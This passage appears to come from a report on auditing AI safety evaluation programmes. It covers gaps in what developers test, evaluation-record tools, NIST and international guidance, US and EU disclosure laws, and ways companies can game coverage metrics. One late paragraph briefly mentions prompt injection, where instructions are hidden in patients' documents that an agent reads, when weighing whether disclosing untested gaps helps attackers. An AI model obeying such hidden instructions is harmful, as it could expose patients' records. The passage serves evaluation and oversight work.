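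If the company tries to close as many gaps as possible, it will start with the cheap ones. Closing all three would raise its coverage from 8 properties to 11, but it would have measured every cheap property and only one of the costly ones. The crisis test costs more than the Spanish test, but a failure in a crisis could contribute to a death. The company should therefore rank the gaps by how much harm could go undetected before it considers what each test costs.

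The programme can also set aside some money to measure a few of the remaining gaps, chosen at random. Over time, the results would show whether the properties it had left unmeasured really are worse, which it can't learn from the measured ones alone.

### Who can carry out the steps

The developer can carry out all eight steps, but it has an interest in the result and may write a short list of properties or record flattering reasons. An outsider can limit this by writing the list, choosing the rerun sample and planting the events.

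An outside auditor with access to staff, logs and unpublished results can distinguish a test that the developer never ran from one whose result it withheld. To do this, the auditor needs records of cancelled and abandoned tests as well as finished reports. The auditor also needs permission to publish, or readers will learn only what the developer chooses to disclose.

An auditor with only public documents can still list the important properties and compare them with the system card. Public prices help with the third step. For example, Hugging Face's overview puts one run of MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, at about $5,500. The auditor can rerun some tests through a public interface but can't plant events in the developer's logs. When a result is missing, the auditor usually has to record "no published result".

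Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation Cards* how much an audit of public records can achieve. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which cover far more than safety. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields they looked for. In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a result for a given model on a given benchmark, so readers had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

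These figures cover only what the public can find, and a developer may have recorded every setting without publishing any. They also come from automated collection, which can miss a detail in an appendix.

### Ready-made aids

Some existing tools and guidelines can help with parts of an audit. Hartmann and colleagues drew ten requirements for measurement tools from the history of Perspective:

| Requirement | What the tool or its maintainers should do |
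|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric, and let users cite a fixed version |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Context | Take account of who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Make scores reflect how far people agree |
| Languages | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from what it evaluates |
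| Transparency | Open the model, training data and labelling rules to outside checks |
| Legitimacy | Define harm together with the people it affects |
| Accountability | Publish audit findings and the changes that follow |
| Sustainability | Spread funding so that one funder's exit can't end the tool |

Hartmann and colleagues consider seven of the ten requirements relevant to any measurement tool. Of the other three, uncertainty and legitimacy matter when people disagree about what counts as harm, and context is specific to abusive language. The list is most useful for the seventh step of the audit, when the auditor examines each outside tool. An auditor can't use it to find properties that the programme doesn't measure, since a company could use a toxicity classifier that met all ten requirements and never test its agent's actions. Hartmann and colleagues have not tested the requirements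 on a new tool or estimated what they would cost. They acknowledge that two of the requirements could threaten privacy, because a tool that considers context needs data about speakers and their targets, and transparency involves publishing details about the people who label the data.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is a shared file format and public collection for evaluation results. The format is designed to record who ran a test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. It can also store individual prompts and replies, including an agent's tool calls. By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

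The format makes the rerun step easier. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, produced with different software. When they reran some HELM tests, they found that the official record for one family of models contained empty answers, which HELM had scored as zero. Their own runs produced real answers with low scores. An auditor with only the average scores could not have found why the two sets of results differed.

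Convenience influenced the format too. Batzner and colleagues gave information its own field only if at least one existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary, and they expected others to be able to report it. This rule makes the format easier to adopt, but it leaves no standard place for information that nobody records yet. Many of the existing fields are empty. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The format also records only tests that someone ran. An auditor can see when a model lacks results on a benchmark that other models have results for, but a property that nobody has measured won't appear at all.

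The 37-item checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* includes an item for documenting the risks a benchmark excludes and its assumptions, such as English text only. The reviewers mark this as low effort, yet only 34% of the 210 benchmarks they studied state which risks they don't cover. Effort is therefore a poor explanation for why the rest leave this out. Designers may not think of it, or may not want to advertise a weakness.

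The reviewers tried the checklist on AIR-Bench 2024, which fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and failed 15. These totals are hard to interpret because they count reporting a random seed the same as involving the people a system could harm. The checklist also assesses only one benchmark at a time, so an auditor who used it on each of a company's tests could still overlook a property that none of those tests covers.

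In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released voluntary draft guidelines on automated benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST writes that such benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but can't meet every objective. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises defining an objective before choosing a benchmark, checking the test for bugs, and qualifying the claims made from the results. The draft also presents releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

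The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They run each task five times and want repetition to be a basic requirement, because an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. They also ask evaluators to report how severe failures are. An organisation could adopt all these recommendations and still neglect properties that no automated benchmark measures.

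*Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. It warns that automatic grading creates "selection pressure" towards things that a machine can easily score. It advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate, state what a test excludes, and check automatic scores against human ones.

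But the network limited this guidance to automated tests, mostly of capabilities, because it expects that new evaluators will probably run those first. It left out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, and studies of people using AI, though it refers readers elsewhere for help with some of these. As a result, even its advice on avoiding convenient proxies covers the more convenient kinds of test first. The network also leaves open whether it is good practice to use a version of a test that needs less computation.

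### What the law requires

No guideline can force a developer to disclose what it didn't test, but several new laws require developers to publish other safety information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), describes this as a duty to publish the results of the assessments that developers "conduct". A developer that never ran a test therefore has no result to publish, and the law doesn't require it to list the tests it didn't run.

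Readers can find some gaps by comparing a developer's published results with the languages and kinds of output that California's law requires its report to list, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If a developer lists Spanish but publishes only English results, evidence for Spanish is missing. Readers have less to compare when a company uses a model only internally. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, large developers submit summaries of the risks from internal use confidentially to a state office, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. An analysis for the California Assembly calls the law "very light-touch".

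New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to the news site The Paypers, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Those duties alone don't produce a list of untested properties. Illinois's SB 315 comes closer to the audit described here. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires annual independent audits from 2028. But if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they won't flag a missing test for a risk the framework leaves out.

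The European Union's code of practice regulates the quality of tests more closely. The international network notes that an appendix to the code requires developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible and that the results are sound under test conditions and carry over to real use. The last requirement makes developers consider where a result stops applying, which should expose some gaps. But it applies only to evaluations that the developer runs, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that disclosures under the EU's AI Act go to regulators instead of the public.

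### Shortcuts, gaming and secrecy

An audit can also favour what is easy to measure, because counting completed checklist items is easier than judging whether a company tested the right things. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on AI evaluation discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target. If regulators rewarded companies for the number of properties they test, companies would have reason to add ones that are easy to test.

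A company could raise the share of properties it measures without running a new test. The clinic company measured 8 of 20 properties, or 40%. If it splits harmful medical advice into five topics that its existing test already covers, it will have measured 12 of 24, or 50%. The auditor can prevent this by setting the list of properties in advance and publishing the full table instead of a single score. Someone outside the company should also approve any later change to the list.

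In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, supports reporting templates but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Auditors can reduce that risk by fixing the questions and letting the evaluator choose how to answer them. For example, they could require every company to explain how it tested languages other than English, without requiring the same benchmark.

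A more serious objection is that a list of gaps could help attackers. If a company announces that it has never tested its agent against instructions hidden in patients' documents, someone may try that attack first. ISED recommends giving different audiences different levels of detail. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive information under suitable controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix a weakness. It would withhold working jailbreaks and test questions about weapons from the public, but describe in general terms how evaluators built the tests.

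The same approach works for gaps. An attacker learns little from "Not tested in Spanish", since anyone can easily try a few Spanish prompts, but a Spanish-speaking clinic learns a great deal. But the company could reasonably keep the details of an untested route into patients' records private until it has tested the route and fixed any problem. It should still publish how many entries it has withheld and the date by which it will review them, and show the full entries to an outside auditor. Otherwise it could use security as an excuse to hide a gap that is merely embarrassing.
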